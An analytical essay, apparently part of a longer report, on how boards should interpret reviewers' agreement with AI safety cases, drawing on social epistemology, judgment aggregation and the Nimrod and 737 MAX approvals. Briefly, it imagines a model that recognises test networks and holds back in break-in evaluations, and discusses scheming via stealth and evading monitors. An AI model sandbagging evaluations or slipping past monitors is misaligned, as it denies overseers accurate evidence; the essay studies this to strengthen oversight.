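A Delphi panel is a way to get a single estimate from a group of experts. Each expert answers alone, and an organiser then sends everyone a summary of the answers. The experts revise their estimates after reading it, and the process repeats until the answers are close together or the planned number of rounds is finished. Developers could use such panels to estimate quantities that no test can measure.

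The AI panel that rated the defeaters in the cyber-misuse case was a Delphi panel with a language model in place of the human experts. Barrett and colleagues ran 50 instances of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and gave each a role, such as economist or policy analyst. The panel ran for up to five rounds, stopping early once the standard deviation of the estimates fell below ten percentage points. The final figure was an average weighted towards the "experts" whose estimates had changed least between rounds.

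Barrett and colleagues tested the method on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. Barrett and colleagues note that the human forecasters had an advantage because they could follow the news until each question closed. For the eight defeaters, the researchers ran the panel ten times, and the standard deviation across runs was only four to seven points.

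The small spread shows that the procedure is repeatable. Another team using the same model and prompts would probably get similar numbers, which is useful because human estimates can vary a great deal between assessors. Greater disagreement may also be a sign of error. On the Metaculus questions, the panel tended to be wrong more often when its members were further apart, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

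Convergence doesn't show that fifty experts agree, because every panel member was the same model. The roles and random variation change how GPT-4o-mini answers, but every instance has the same training, so a mistaken estimate of how often companies hide cyberattacks would affect the economist and the policy analyst alike. The procedure also encourages agreement by showing each member the others' answers, and the weighting favours members whose answers don't change, whether or not they are right. The forecasting test is better evidence for the method than convergence, because it compared the panel's answers with real events. Nobody has tested the panel's answers about the defeaters in this way.

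Some of these problems affect human panels too. According to Miller's survey, some studies find that open discussion brings groups closer to the truth, and others find that it makes them more extreme. Cass Sunstein and Miriam Solomon conclude that it is better to collect people's judgements separately and then combine them. A Delphi panel begins by collecting answers separately, so the first-round answers are the best evidence of what its members thought independently. An organiser who keeps only the final figure loses that evidence.

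### Does matching a human reviewer make an AI safe?

Lee and colleagues illustrate their approach to safety cases with a government system for evaluating suppliers' bids for public contracts. Two people normally score each bid separately and settle any discrepancy by discussion or by bringing in a third person. In the pilot, GPT-4o replaced one of the two. The safety case's top-level claim is that the new process is "at least as safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one.

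Bids have no agreed correct score, so Lee and colleagues compared the AI's consistency with a human to the consistency between two humans. They deliberately did not train the AI on past decisions, since that would have inflated its agreement with people. On 200 synthetic tenders, the AI and a human were inconsistent 2.8% of the time and two humans 3.0% of the time, against a limit of 5%. They concluded that the government can safely adopt the system, with continued monitoring.

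The paper's use of the limit is confusing, because it defines the limit as applying to the difference between the two pairs, which was −0.2 points, but then applies it to the 2.8% inconsistency rate. If the limit is for the difference, the AI and the human could be inconsistent on up to 8% of tenders and still pass. If it is for the rate, someone has to explain why 5% is tolerable. The difference is tiny, since 0.2% of 200 tenders is less than half a tender.

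The bigger problem is inferring safety from consistency. To simplify, suppose each reviewer only accepts or rejects a bid, and every decision is either right or wrong. If the AI and the human disagree on 2.8% of bids, their error rates can't differ by more than 2.8 percentage points. So if the human is wrong 1% of the time, the AI is wrong at most 3.8% of the time. This is evidence that the AI is safe, but it depends on knowing the human's error rate.

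An inconsistency rate of 3.0% is compatible with both low and high error rates. Two people who are each wrong on 1.5% of bids, independently, would disagree on about 3% of bids. So would two people who are each wrong on 10% of bids but make the same mistake on 8.5%, perhaps because both are impressed by polished writing. In the first case, the old process works well. In the second, it lets through a mistake on about one bid in twelve, and an AI with the same bias would match it closely.

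A lower inconsistency rate between a human and an AI reviewer is not always an improvement. One reason to have two reviewers is that one may catch what the other misses. An AI that copied the human's decision would have an inconsistency rate of zero, the best possible result, but would catch nothing the human missed.

Matching past human judgement supports the safety claim when there is separate evidence that the old process was safe enough, for example from audits, appeals or how the contracts turned out. The test cases must also resemble real bids, including difficult bids and bids from suppliers who know an AI will read them. The AI's mistakes must be no worse and no more concentrated than the human mistakes they replace. Without such evidence, the 2.8% supports only the narrower claim that, on these synthetic cases, the AI was about as consistent with a human reviewer as another human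 was.

The last condition is easy to miss if each decision is checked on its own. Human reviewers have different prejudices, so a supplier who loses in one department may win in another. If every department used the same model, the supplier could lose everywhere for the same bad reason. Kim and colleagues found signs of this in a hiring simulation. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been unsuitable for every job, but shared errors probably kept out others.

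### When is consensus good evidence?

Board members can't check everything themselves, so if they distrust all expert agreement, they have little left to go on. Miller argues that we can infer that a claim is true from a consensus about it, even when we have no other way to check, if shared knowledge is the best explanation of why the experts agree. They might instead agree because they were lucky, because something systematically misled them, or because they had other reasons to present a united front. In 1956, for example, leading American geneticists issued a joint report on atomic radiation that hid major disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject, and they thought the public couldn't cope with scientific uncertainty.

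Miller gives three conditions that together make knowledge the best explanation:

- **Social calibration:** the experts mean the same thing by their key terms and share standards of evidence.
- **Apparent consilience of evidence:** different kinds of evidence all seem to support the conclusion.
- **Social diversity:** the people who agree have different backgrounds, interests and sources of money.

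The first condition excludes agreement on words alone. Reviewers who use "severe harm" in different senses have accepted different claims, possibly for incompatible reasons. Miller doesn't require them to share every belief. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about reality, but they use the same mathematics and experimental tests, and their consensus covers those.

The second condition deals with the shared flawed test. Suppose a fourth reviewer of Model M has the same individual error rates as the others but relies on the model's training records, which the flaw in the break-in tests doesn't affect. If this reviewer also accepts, the ratio rises from 3.6 to about 11, and the probability that the case is good rises to 0.92. A fourth acceptance based on the same tests would lower the ratio to 3.3.

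Miller illustrates the third condition with an imaginary consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. Several kinds of studies support it, and nothing seems wrong with their methods, but tobacco companies turn out to have paid for all of them. The variety of evidence is then no longer reassuring, because the funding better explains why the studies agree. A developer that chose and paid every reviewer of its safety case would raise a similar suspicion, even if each reviewer used a different method.

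Diverse biases don't always cancel out, however. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, though the main cause was a bacterium. According to Miller, the mistake lasted for several unrelated reasons. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies earned more from long-term antacid treatment than they would have from a single course of antibiotics. A developer that wants to launch, a regulator short of staff and an auditor who hopes for more work could also reach the same wrong answer for different reasons.

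Miller thinks experts who criticise one another and divide up the work can reach better conclusions than any of them would alone, even though their opinions are no longer independent. Suppose the three reviewers of Model M deliberate and, as a group, accept 90% of good cases but only 5% of bad ones. They are then 18 times as likely to accept a good case as a bad one, so their joint acceptance is much stronger evidence than three separate acceptances that all depend on one flawed test. When a panel deliberates, the error rate of its joint verdict matters more than how many reviewers sign it.

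These conditions were meant for scientific communities, which may have thousands of members and many years to find their mistakes. A safety review may have six people and three months, so it will usually meet the conditions less well. Miller treats them as matters of degree, so a weaker consensus can still be some evidence that a safety case is right.

Other philosophers doubt that social diversity is needed. Jacob Stegenga argues that a consensus can be justified if experts consider all the available evidence, judge it by several criteria and use methods strict enough to limit personal interpretation. He thinks diversity often helps with the first two, but too much of it can make the third harder. If he is right, a board could rely on like-minded reviewers as long as their methods were rigorous. But the methods in Miller's smoking example also seemed rigorous until someone raised the question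 of who had funded the studies.

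## How can reviewers agree for the wrong reasons?

Three reviewers may all accept a safety case because it is good. The table lists six other possible reasons for their agreement, each with an example from an imagined review of Model M.

| How the agreement came about | Example | What is wrong with the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Shared false premise | All the reviewers believe that Model M did its best in the practice break-ins. In fact it recognised the networks and held back. | Mistaken |
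| Different readings of one term | The case covers "internal deployment". One reviewer takes this to mean the research team, another the whole company. | Incompatible |
| Incompatible premises | One reviewer thinks the monitoring is broken but the access limits work. Another thinks the access limits are broken but the monitoring works. | Incompatible |
| Deference to an earlier approver | The auditor signs because the regulator has signed, and assumes that somebody there checked the test logs. | Absent |
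| Interest in a quick approval | An executive whose bonus depends on the launch date signs to avoid a delay. | Absent |
| A well-made document | A reviewer confirms that every section is complete and every reference works, but never asks whether the sub-claims support the claim above them. | Absent |

Several of these can happen in one review. An executive in a hurry will probably welcome a tidy document, and the auditor may then defer to the executive. Reviewers have approved documents without checking them, as the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in 2006 showed.

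Model M may be safe even if everyone signed carelessly. An auditor can't repeat all of the regulator's work, so deferring to the regulator can be sensible, but then the board shouldn't count the auditor's signature as a second check.

By asking a reviewer a few questions, a board can often discover that the reviewer has no reasons for agreeing. Incompatible reasons are harder to find, because each reviewer may give a careful and well-informed answer, and the conflict appears only when somebody compares the answers.

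### Three reviewers and three conditions

Suppose everyone agrees that Model M could cause severe harm by scheming only if three conditions all hold: it has stealth, it has situational awareness, and it has access to a critical system. The three reviewers reach these views:

| | Stealth? | Situational awareness? | Access to a critical system? | Accept the safety case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
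| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each reviewer reasons correctly, because a model that lacks even one of the conditions can't cause this kind of harm. Each thinks a different condition is missing, so all three accept the case. But if the panel votes on the conditions one at a time, it finds by two votes to one that Model M meets each of them. The panel would then have to reject the case it accepted unanimously, because the top-level claim would be unsupported, although the votes wouldn't show that the model will cause severe harm.

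The reviewers' reasons can greatly change a board's estimate. Suppose each condition has an even chance of holding, and each reviewer judges each condition correctly 80% of the time, with all conditions and judgments independent. Before the review, the chance that at least one condition is missing is 87.5%. A board that sees only the three acceptances should raise this to 98%, but a board that also sees the reasons should lower it to 49%. For each condition, two reviewers judge that it holds and one judges that it doesn't, so it is 80% likely to hold. The chance that all three hold is therefore 0.8³, or about 51%.

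More reliable reviewers would weaken the developer's case. If each judgement were 90% reliable, the majority view on each condition would be more likely to be right, and the chance that a condition is missing would fall to 27%. The same three signatures can therefore be strong evidence for the case or evidence against it, depending on what the reviewers believed when they signed.

### The discursive dilemma

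Philosophers and legal scholars have studied this pattern in other groups. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three employees who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to buy it if and only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different premise, so all three vote against the purchase, although each premise has majority support.

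List and Pettit call the problem the discursive dilemma. A group that votes separately on connected questions can end up with inconsistent views even though each member is consistent. They prove that changing the voting rule doesn't get rid of it. Their theorem covers any group of at least two people who judge two separate propositions, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and its negation. No procedure for turning the members' judgements into the group's judgements can meet all of these requirements:

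- **Universal domain:** the procedure works for every possible combination of members' judgements, provided that each member is rational.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which member holds which view.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
- **Collective rationality:** the group accepts each proposition or its negation, never both, and accepts whatever follows logically from what it has accepted.

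A review panel that wants a joint view on every step of a safety case must therefore give something up. It could vote only on the conditions and let the conclusion follow, which gives up systematicity and leads it to reject the case. It could let a chairperson decide, which gives up anonymity. Or it could endorse only what everyone accepts, which in the example means saying that Model M lacks at least one of the three conditions without being able to say which.

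One premise of Google DeepMind's inability case is that the model lacks stealth or lacks situational awareness. Reviewers can unanimously accept an "or" premise like this while disagreeing about each half of it. If three reviewers accept it, at least two must agree on a capability the model lacks, so at least one half has majority support. Four reviewers could split two against two, leaving neither half with a majority.

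The theorem doesn't show how often panels run into the problem, or which answer is correct when the votes conflict. List and Pettit show that an odd-numbered group can safely use majority voting if its members can stand in a single line where, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose own views are consistent. Reviewers might line up like this if they differed mainly in how much they trust AI models.

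In *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (2005), the economist Klaus Nehring examines cases where premise-by-premise voting overturns a unanimous verdict. According to the paper, a panel can avoid this conflict in the three-condition example by affirming a condition only if more than two-thirds of its members do. With three reviewers, all three must affirm it, so the panel would affirm none of the conditions and clear Model M. The rule restores consistency, but it is a poor default for safety because one optimist in three would be enough for the panel to treat stealth as missing.

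Nehring proves that even this kind of repair is impossible for more complicated decisions. The proof covers yes-or-no decisions that depend on at least five premises, none of which is necessary or sufficient on its own. If the group settles each premise separately, every rule except giving one person all the power can sometimes overturn a unanimous verdict.

Whether that is bad depends on whose decision it is. Nehring argues that a unanimous verdict deserves great weight when a group's members decide about their own interests, but much less when they share responsibility for a decision, as judges do. Reviewers of a safety case are more like judges. Three reviewers who accept a risk to a town owe a common reason for doing so, whereas three residents who unanimously accept a risk to themselves arguably don't.

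### Spurious unanimity

In economics, the Pareto principle is that society should prefer one option to another if everyone does. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objects that people can share a preference for opposite reasons, which he calls spurious unanimity.

In Mongin's example, a poor country has to decide whether to let an international organisation build a bridge to its rich neighbour. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect it to bring in so many products and people that their way of life, which they consider backward, will disappear. The others love the traditional way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to make life more convenient while changing little else. Mongin argues that the organisation shouldn't treat this unanimous support as a reason to pay for the bridge, because each group supports it for a reason that the other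 group thinks is mistaken.

Suppose option *a* leads to outcome *c* if some event E happens and to outcome *c′* if it doesn't, while option *b* does the reverse. One person prefers *c* and thinks E is more likely than not, while another prefers *c′* and thinks E is less likely than not. Both choose *a* because each thinks it is more likely to bring the outcome they want. Mongin shows that such cases are easy to construct in the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, and that there are infinitely many if two people differ at all in their probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders.

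A board's minutes could similarly record a unanimous vote even though directors had opposite reasons for it. One director might vote to let Model M do research inside the company because she wants the next model sooner and expects Model M to speed it up. Another might vote for it because he wants progress to stay slow and expects Model M to make almost no difference to the next model.

Mongin concludes only that spurious unanimity doesn't oblige an observer to adopt the shared preference, not that the opposite choice is better. His observer may use only the members' preferences and reasons, and has no way to choose between conflicting reasons. A board reviewing a safety case is in a better position because it can look at the evidence or ask for another test.

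His term is also narrower than the sense of spurious agreement needed here. He assumes that people are thoughtful and have good reasons of their own, so the term excludes approvals given out of haste or deference. And if one flawed test misleads three reviewers in the same way, their unanimity is genuine in his sense because they share the same reasons.

Another of Mongin's examples shows that an observer should sometimes believe the opposite of what everyone reports. Suppose one ball in ten in an urn is white. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back. Each then says whether the number of white balls drawn between them is more likely to be odd or even, and both say odd. Anyone who drew black would have said even, since the other person probably drew black too. So both must have drawn white, and the total is two, which is even. The two people would have worked this out if they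 had heard each other's answers.

The reviewers who disagree about the safeguards are in a similar position. One has found that the monitoring is broken but relies on the access limits, and the other has found the reverse. Each accepts the case because one working safeguard is enough. If both findings are right, Model M has no working safeguards, and either reviewer would probably change their mind after talking briefly with the other.

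### Why a third approval may add nothing

Reviewers can also lose information by paying attention to each other. Suppose they decide in turn, and each sees the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them. Before any checks, the safety case is equally likely to be good or bad. Each reviewer first does a private check that gives the right answer 70% of the time.

The first reviewer follows her own check, so she accepts if it is favourable. If the second reviewer's check is then unfavourable, he has one finding on each side, and we assume he follows his own. Two acceptances therefore reveal two favourable checks. If the third reviewer's check is unfavourable, she has two findings in favour and one against, which makes it 70% likely that the case is good, so she accepts too. Everyone after her is in the same position. Economists call this an information cascade.

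The third reviewer would have accepted the case whatever she found, so her approval adds no evidence that it is good. The chance that the case is good is about 84% after two acceptances, and still 84% after thirty. If three reviewers had each accepted it without seeing the others' verdicts, the chance would have risen to 93%.

If the case is bad, there is a 9% chance that the first two reviewers are both misled and everyone else follows them. A false cascade can also start later, after some disagreement, so in a long enough queue about 16% of bad cases would end up with every later reviewer accepting them. By Condorcet's theorem, a large panel of the same reviewers voting independently would almost never accept a bad case.

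Every reviewer in the queue is diligent and honest. The third reviewer did her check and drew a sensible conclusion from everything she knew, but the next reviewer sees only her acceptance and not her doubt. A cascade is also easy to break. Thirty approvals may rest on only two favourable checks, so one much more reliable check should overturn them. For example, a reviewer whose unfavourable check was 95% reliable would be right to reject the case.

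Real reviewers usually see some of each other's reasons, so a pure cascade is probably rare. Weaker forms are easy to imagine, especially when a senior person speaks first. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that, as a simple precaution, all six team members read the case alone and noted their concerns before working on it together.

### Can people act together without shared reasons?

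Groups would get little done if they had to agree about everything first. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that disagreement about reasons is often harmless and sometimes valuable. He says people in court try to agree on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, without settling the underlying principles. If they disagree about an abstract question, they move to a more specific one. He thinks this makes society more stable and lets people with very different outlooks show each other respect.

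Reviewers can agree on a safeguard without sharing all their reasons for it, which is a strong objection to demanding that they do. One reviewer might oppose putting Model M in charge of a plant's valves because it would lower total welfare, and another because it would violate the residents' rights. Both can agree that nobody should let the model open a valve without a human's approval, since a mistaken release could kill people. A board would be foolish to wait for them to settle moral philosophy first.

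But in the agreements Sunstein describes, people agree on the result and the more specific reasons for it while leaving the deepest questions open. The three reviewers in the example instead share the general theory, that severe harm requires three conditions, and disagree about specific facts, such as whether Model M can get past its monitors. Moving to a more specific question would only make their disagreement more obvious.

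People can also agree on abstract words and leave the details for later. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, describes agreements on phrases such as "freedom of speech" as crucial to making constitutions. Judges and legislators can work out their meaning over many years. This kind of agreement works badly for "Model M is safe for internal deployment", because staff will start using the model as soon as the panel signs. If reviewers can't agree on what that phrase covers, they could still approve something specific, such as a month's use by forty named researchers.

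An incompletely theorized agreement can therefore be a good reason to act without being good evidence that a factual claim is true. The three reviewers might all support a small trial with extra monitoring for different reasons, and the trial might be sensible, but their support wouldn't show that Model M lacks the ability to cause severe harm.

### Which reasons add up?

Different reasons for the same factual claim can also be better evidence than one. Safety engineers sometimes support a claim with a "multi-legged" argument, in which each leg uses different evidence, hoping that one will hold if another fails. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) calculated how much a second leg helps in a simplified example.

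The claim is that a protection system fails less than once in every thousand times it has to act. The argument for it has two legs. The first is 4,602 tests without a failure, which depends on the oracle that decides whether the system passed. The second is a formal verification that the system matches its specification, which depends on the specification being correct. Under one set of illustrative assumptions, either leg alone leaves 12% doubt about the claim, and the two together leave 4.5%.

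The improvement is large, but multiplying the two doubts would have given only 1.4%. The legs are not independent, because someone who misunderstood what the system should do may have got both the specification and the oracle wrong. Under other assumptions, the second leg hardly helps. In one calculation, the doubt was 12% with verification alone, 7.4% with testing alone, and 6.2% with both.

Littlewood and Wright also found that good news can lower confidence. In an extreme example, an assessor starts out 99.6% confident in the claim, but after 17,921 tests without a failure, that confidence falls to 67%. A broken oracle would also report no failures, so the perfect record raises the probability that the oracle is defective from 0.6% to 47%. Similarly, if the two legs' assumptions are very likely to be wrong together, a successful verification can slightly reduce the confidence gained from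 testing. Littlewood and Wright found some of these results by searching for unusual inputs, and they take no position on whether real experts' beliefs would lead to them. But a reviewer of Model M could reasonably become suspicious if the model failed hundreds of easy break-ins without making progress on any of them.

The legs of an argument can also contradict each other. In the example, verification is meant to show that the system is perfect, while testing only has to show that failures are rare. One test failure might be compatible with the claim that failures are rare, but it would refute the claim that the system is perfect.

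The three reviewers' reasons for accepting the Model M case seem to support it more strongly together than any one does alone. The model could lack all three of stealth, situational awareness and access, and lacking any one would be enough. If each reviewer had studied only one condition and formed no view about the others, they would have a three-legged argument. The table compares the possibilities under the same assumptions as before.

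| What the board knows | Chance that at least one condition is missing |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the review | 87.5% |
| All three accept, for unknown reasons | 98% |
| Each finds a different condition missing and hasn't examined the others | 99% |
| Each finds a different condition missing and thinks the other two hold | 49% |

In the last two rows, the reviewers' reasons for accepting the case are the same from one row to the next, but their beliefs about each other's reasons differ. Reviewer 1's claim that Model M has situational awareness is evidence against reviewer 2's only reason for accepting. A board that asks each reviewer for just one sufficient reason would not discover this conflict.

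Reviewers can accept a safety case for reasons that can't all be true. Suppose one reviewer accepts the case because Model M can't break into networks, and another because it can but has proved trustworthy by choosing not to. Evidence for the first reason undermines the second, since not breaking in doesn't show that a model is trustworthy if it couldn't have done so anyway. The developer could make the two reasons compatible legs of the same argument by changing the second to the claim that Model M wouldn't break in even if it could. The developer would then need evidence about how a more capable Model M would behave, which the forty failed break-ins don't provide.

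## What has happened when every party approved a faulty safety case?

On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, was flying over Helmand Province in Afghanistan. Within ninety seconds of refuelling in mid-air, the crew received a fire warning and a smoke warning. They sent a mayday call and turned towards Kandahar. Six minutes after the fire warning, a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people on board died. This timeline comes from *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), a speech by Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who had led the official inquiry.

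Fuel had escaped into a compartment that contained a pipe at about 400 degrees, and Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the pipe ignited it. Enemy fire played no part. The crew could not reach the compartment, and it had no automatic fire extinguisher. Most of the wreckage later disappeared, and people still disagree about where the fuel came from. Haddon-Cave thought it had most likely overflowed during refuelling, but the coroner reached a different conclusion. BAE Systems, whose predecessor companies had built the aircraft, said that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The aircraft's safety case had already listed a fire in that compartment as a hazard.

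### How the Nimrod safety case won approval

In the executive summary of *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work ran from 2001 to 2005, and new regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002.

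BAE handed the case over with 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", so at least 40% still needed work. The two percentages can't be added because the groups overlapped. Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot pipe, had both labels.

Haddon-Cave concluded that at the 2004 handover meetings BAE gave the others the misleading impression that it had finished the task properly, and that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. For many of these hazards, BAE's reports only vaguely recommended further work. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave recalled that the sign-off had happened "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

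QinetiQ could have uncovered the problem by reading the reports. Instead, it sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting and later signed off BAE's work without having read any of them. It had also never clarified its role as independent adviser.

The ministry's project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the safety case without enough supervision. It also signed without reading BAE's reports carefully. The team then rated the outstanding hazards itself and classified H73 as "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave said it plainly was not. This was worse than overlooking H73, because anyone who later consulted the list would have thought somebody had assessed the risk and found it acceptable.

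### Why did nobody look harder?

The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the type had flown successfully for thirty years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Someone who already believes an aircraft is safe sees an open hazard as incomplete paperwork and has little reason to read several volumes of analysis.

Thirty years of flying was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because the aircraft had changed. Its builders fitted the original hot pipe in about 1969, added a second duct to the system in about 1979 and installed permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. By the handover meetings, the aircraft had flown with all three for about fifteen years. The air force had also used the fleet much more heavily since the late 1990s, and the aircraft were getting old. Even if nothing had changed, thirty years without a failure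 would give only about an even chance of another thirty without one, according to Bloomfield and Rushby's rule.

The ministry was also under pressure to save money. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the Review, describes a target of cutting the logistics organisation's costs by 20% in about five years. Full airworthiness audits ended during these years. The project team's leader, George Baber, told the inquiry that he felt "abandoned" after the ministry removed a tier of senior officers above him. Haddon-Cave accepted that such pressures partly explained the team's failures but did not think they excused them.

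The air and ground crews who worked with the Nimrod every day might have been less confident. None of those at RAF Kinloss, its home base, helped prepare the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

### Which warnings were visible before the accident?

The clearest warning was in the list of hazards, which had entries marked "Open" even though the maker was presenting the work as complete. Anyone could have counted those entries and asked about the discrepancy without understanding fuel systems.

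Another warning came in November 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured on a different Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". The safety case was not finished until 2005, so there was still time to reconsider H73.

Other documents were less specific. In 1998 a review team warned that falling resources and rising demands threatened the fleet's airworthiness, but its concerns were dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The team was right about the general danger, but it wrote mostly about staffing and workload, and nobody could have predicted this particular fire from those concerns. The Nimrod had also leaked fuel repeatedly in the 1970s and 1980s, and people came to see the leaks as normal because they had not caused a disaster.

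BAE Systems (2009) accepted full responsibility for its failings and apologised. According to Army Technology, Baber told the inquest that mistakes in the hazard assessment had caused his team to miss the fault, and he called the position of the fuel couplings beside a hot pipe a "fundamental design flaw".

Parts of the Review remain controversial. An undated website, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, disputes when the failures began and how Haddon-Cave divided the blame. In *Normalisation of Deviance*, Pennington points out that the inquiry had no statutory powers and sat in Ministry of Defence premises, although he thinks its conclusions left no doubt about its independence. The dispute over blame matters less for judging the approvals than it does to the people Haddon-Cave named, because QinetiQ's signature on unread reports would be worthless as evidence whoever was most at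 fault.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX failed differently. Boeing had to show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the aircraft met the certification rules, rather than submit a safety case in the British sense. The FAA approved the first MAX on 8 March 2017, according to the preliminary findings in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). A Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 157, according to Insurance Journal's *House Report Slams FAA, Boeing for ‘Horrific Culmination’ of Failures* (2020). The authorities grounded the aircraft only after the second crash.

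Investigators concentrated on MCAS, flight-control software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had assumed that pilots could cope with an MCAS malfunction even if they knew nothing about the software. The House committee identified this assumption as one of the main faults in an 18-month investigation, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). AirInsight (2020) reports that some people inside Boeing had raised concerns about MCAS, but the company dismissed those concerns or addressed them inadequately.

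The FAA was poorly placed to correct the mistake because it depended on Boeing for information about the aircraft and for some of the people who checked it. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports the committee's finding that Boeing withheld crucial information about MCAS from the FAA, pilots and its own customers. The FAA had also let Boeing employees do some of the certification work on its behalf.

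Boeing also argued from past success. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from past disasters, describes how Boeing told regulators that the software's record on a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence for the MAX. That argument holds only if the software would work the same way on both aircraft. There were important differences, and nobody told the pilots about them.

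The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote its final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Readers may therefore want to treat the report's judgements about Boeing's culture and motives more cautiously than its account of who did the certification work.

### How independent were the approvals?

The table compares the approvals in the two cases.

| Who approved | What the approval relied on | Was it a separate check? |
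|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Its own unfinished hazard analysis | No. BAE was judging its own work. |
| QinetiQ | What BAE told it | No. It repeated BAE's judgement without reading the reports. |
| Nimrod project team, when it signed off BAE's work | What BAE told it, with little checking | No. It also repeated BAE's judgement. |
| Nimrod project team, when it rated the remaining hazards | Its own assessment | Yes, but it was wrong about H73. |
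| Boeing employees working for the FAA | Boeing's data and assumptions | No. They worked for the company that wanted the certificate. |
| FAA | Incomplete information from Boeing, and work by Boeing employees | Partly. It was a separate body, but Boeing controlled much of what it knew. |

QinetiQ's signature should not have changed anyone's confidence in the safety case, because a reviewer who signs without reading would sign a bad case as readily as a good one. The FAA's approval was probably stronger evidence, since its staff did examine the aircraft, but they could not object to details of MCAS that Boeing had kept from them.

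The project team's rating of H73 shows that a separate judgement is not necessarily a good one. BAE had left the hazard unclassified, and the team rated it "Tolerable" after making its own assessment. Haddon-Cave found the basis for that assessment "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic".

Some approvals elsewhere failed because the auditors checked only procedure. Haddon-Cave found that audits of military safety cases tended to examine process rather than substance. Lord Cullen had heard the same complaint during his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, when a former inspector of railways said that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

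For the Nimrod, however, even a competent check of procedure would have helped. QinetiQ broke the relevant regulations and standards when it signed, and the project team did not follow its own safety management plan. An auditor who knew nothing about aircraft could have asked QinetiQ which reports it had read. The same auditor would probably have learned less from the MAX paperwork, because what the FAA received lacked the crucial information.

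Haddon-Cave also warned against taking comfort from consensus. He said it is easy for people at a safety meeting to "hold hands and have warm feelings", and that he preferred a "Mr Awkward" at the back of the room. Neither QinetiQ nor the project team played that role at the handover.

### Are accidents a biased sample?

Operators can't normally fly aircraft that regulators reject, so almost every aircraft that crashes in service had been approved by somebody. Unanimous approval of XV230 and the MAX is therefore not evidence that approval is usually worthless.

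Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 aircraft designs, 100 of which have a fatal fault, and catch 95 of the faults. The five faulty aircraft they miss enter service and eventually crash, and investigators find that all five had full approval. If the reviewers had caught only five of the faults, 95 aircraft would have crashed, and investigators would again have found that all of them had full approval. To tell careful reviewers from careless ones, investigators would need to know how many faults the reviewers had caught, and they don't usually collect that information in an accident inquiry.

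After the fire, H73 stands out, but in 2004 it was one of many open hazards, and a reader could not have known that this one would kill people. It is fair to criticise the reviewers for approving a case with so many hazards unfinished, but not simply for failing to pick out H73. Approving the case would have been a mistake even if XV230 had flown safely until it retired.

Haddon-Cave's findings suggest that the Nimrod case was not unusual. He listed a dozen shortcomings of military safety cases in general, including excessive length, obscure language and authors who had little practical knowledge of the aircraft. Most aircraft with such safety cases presumably did not crash. Perhaps the faults were often harmless, or careful crews and sound engineering made up for them.

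### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

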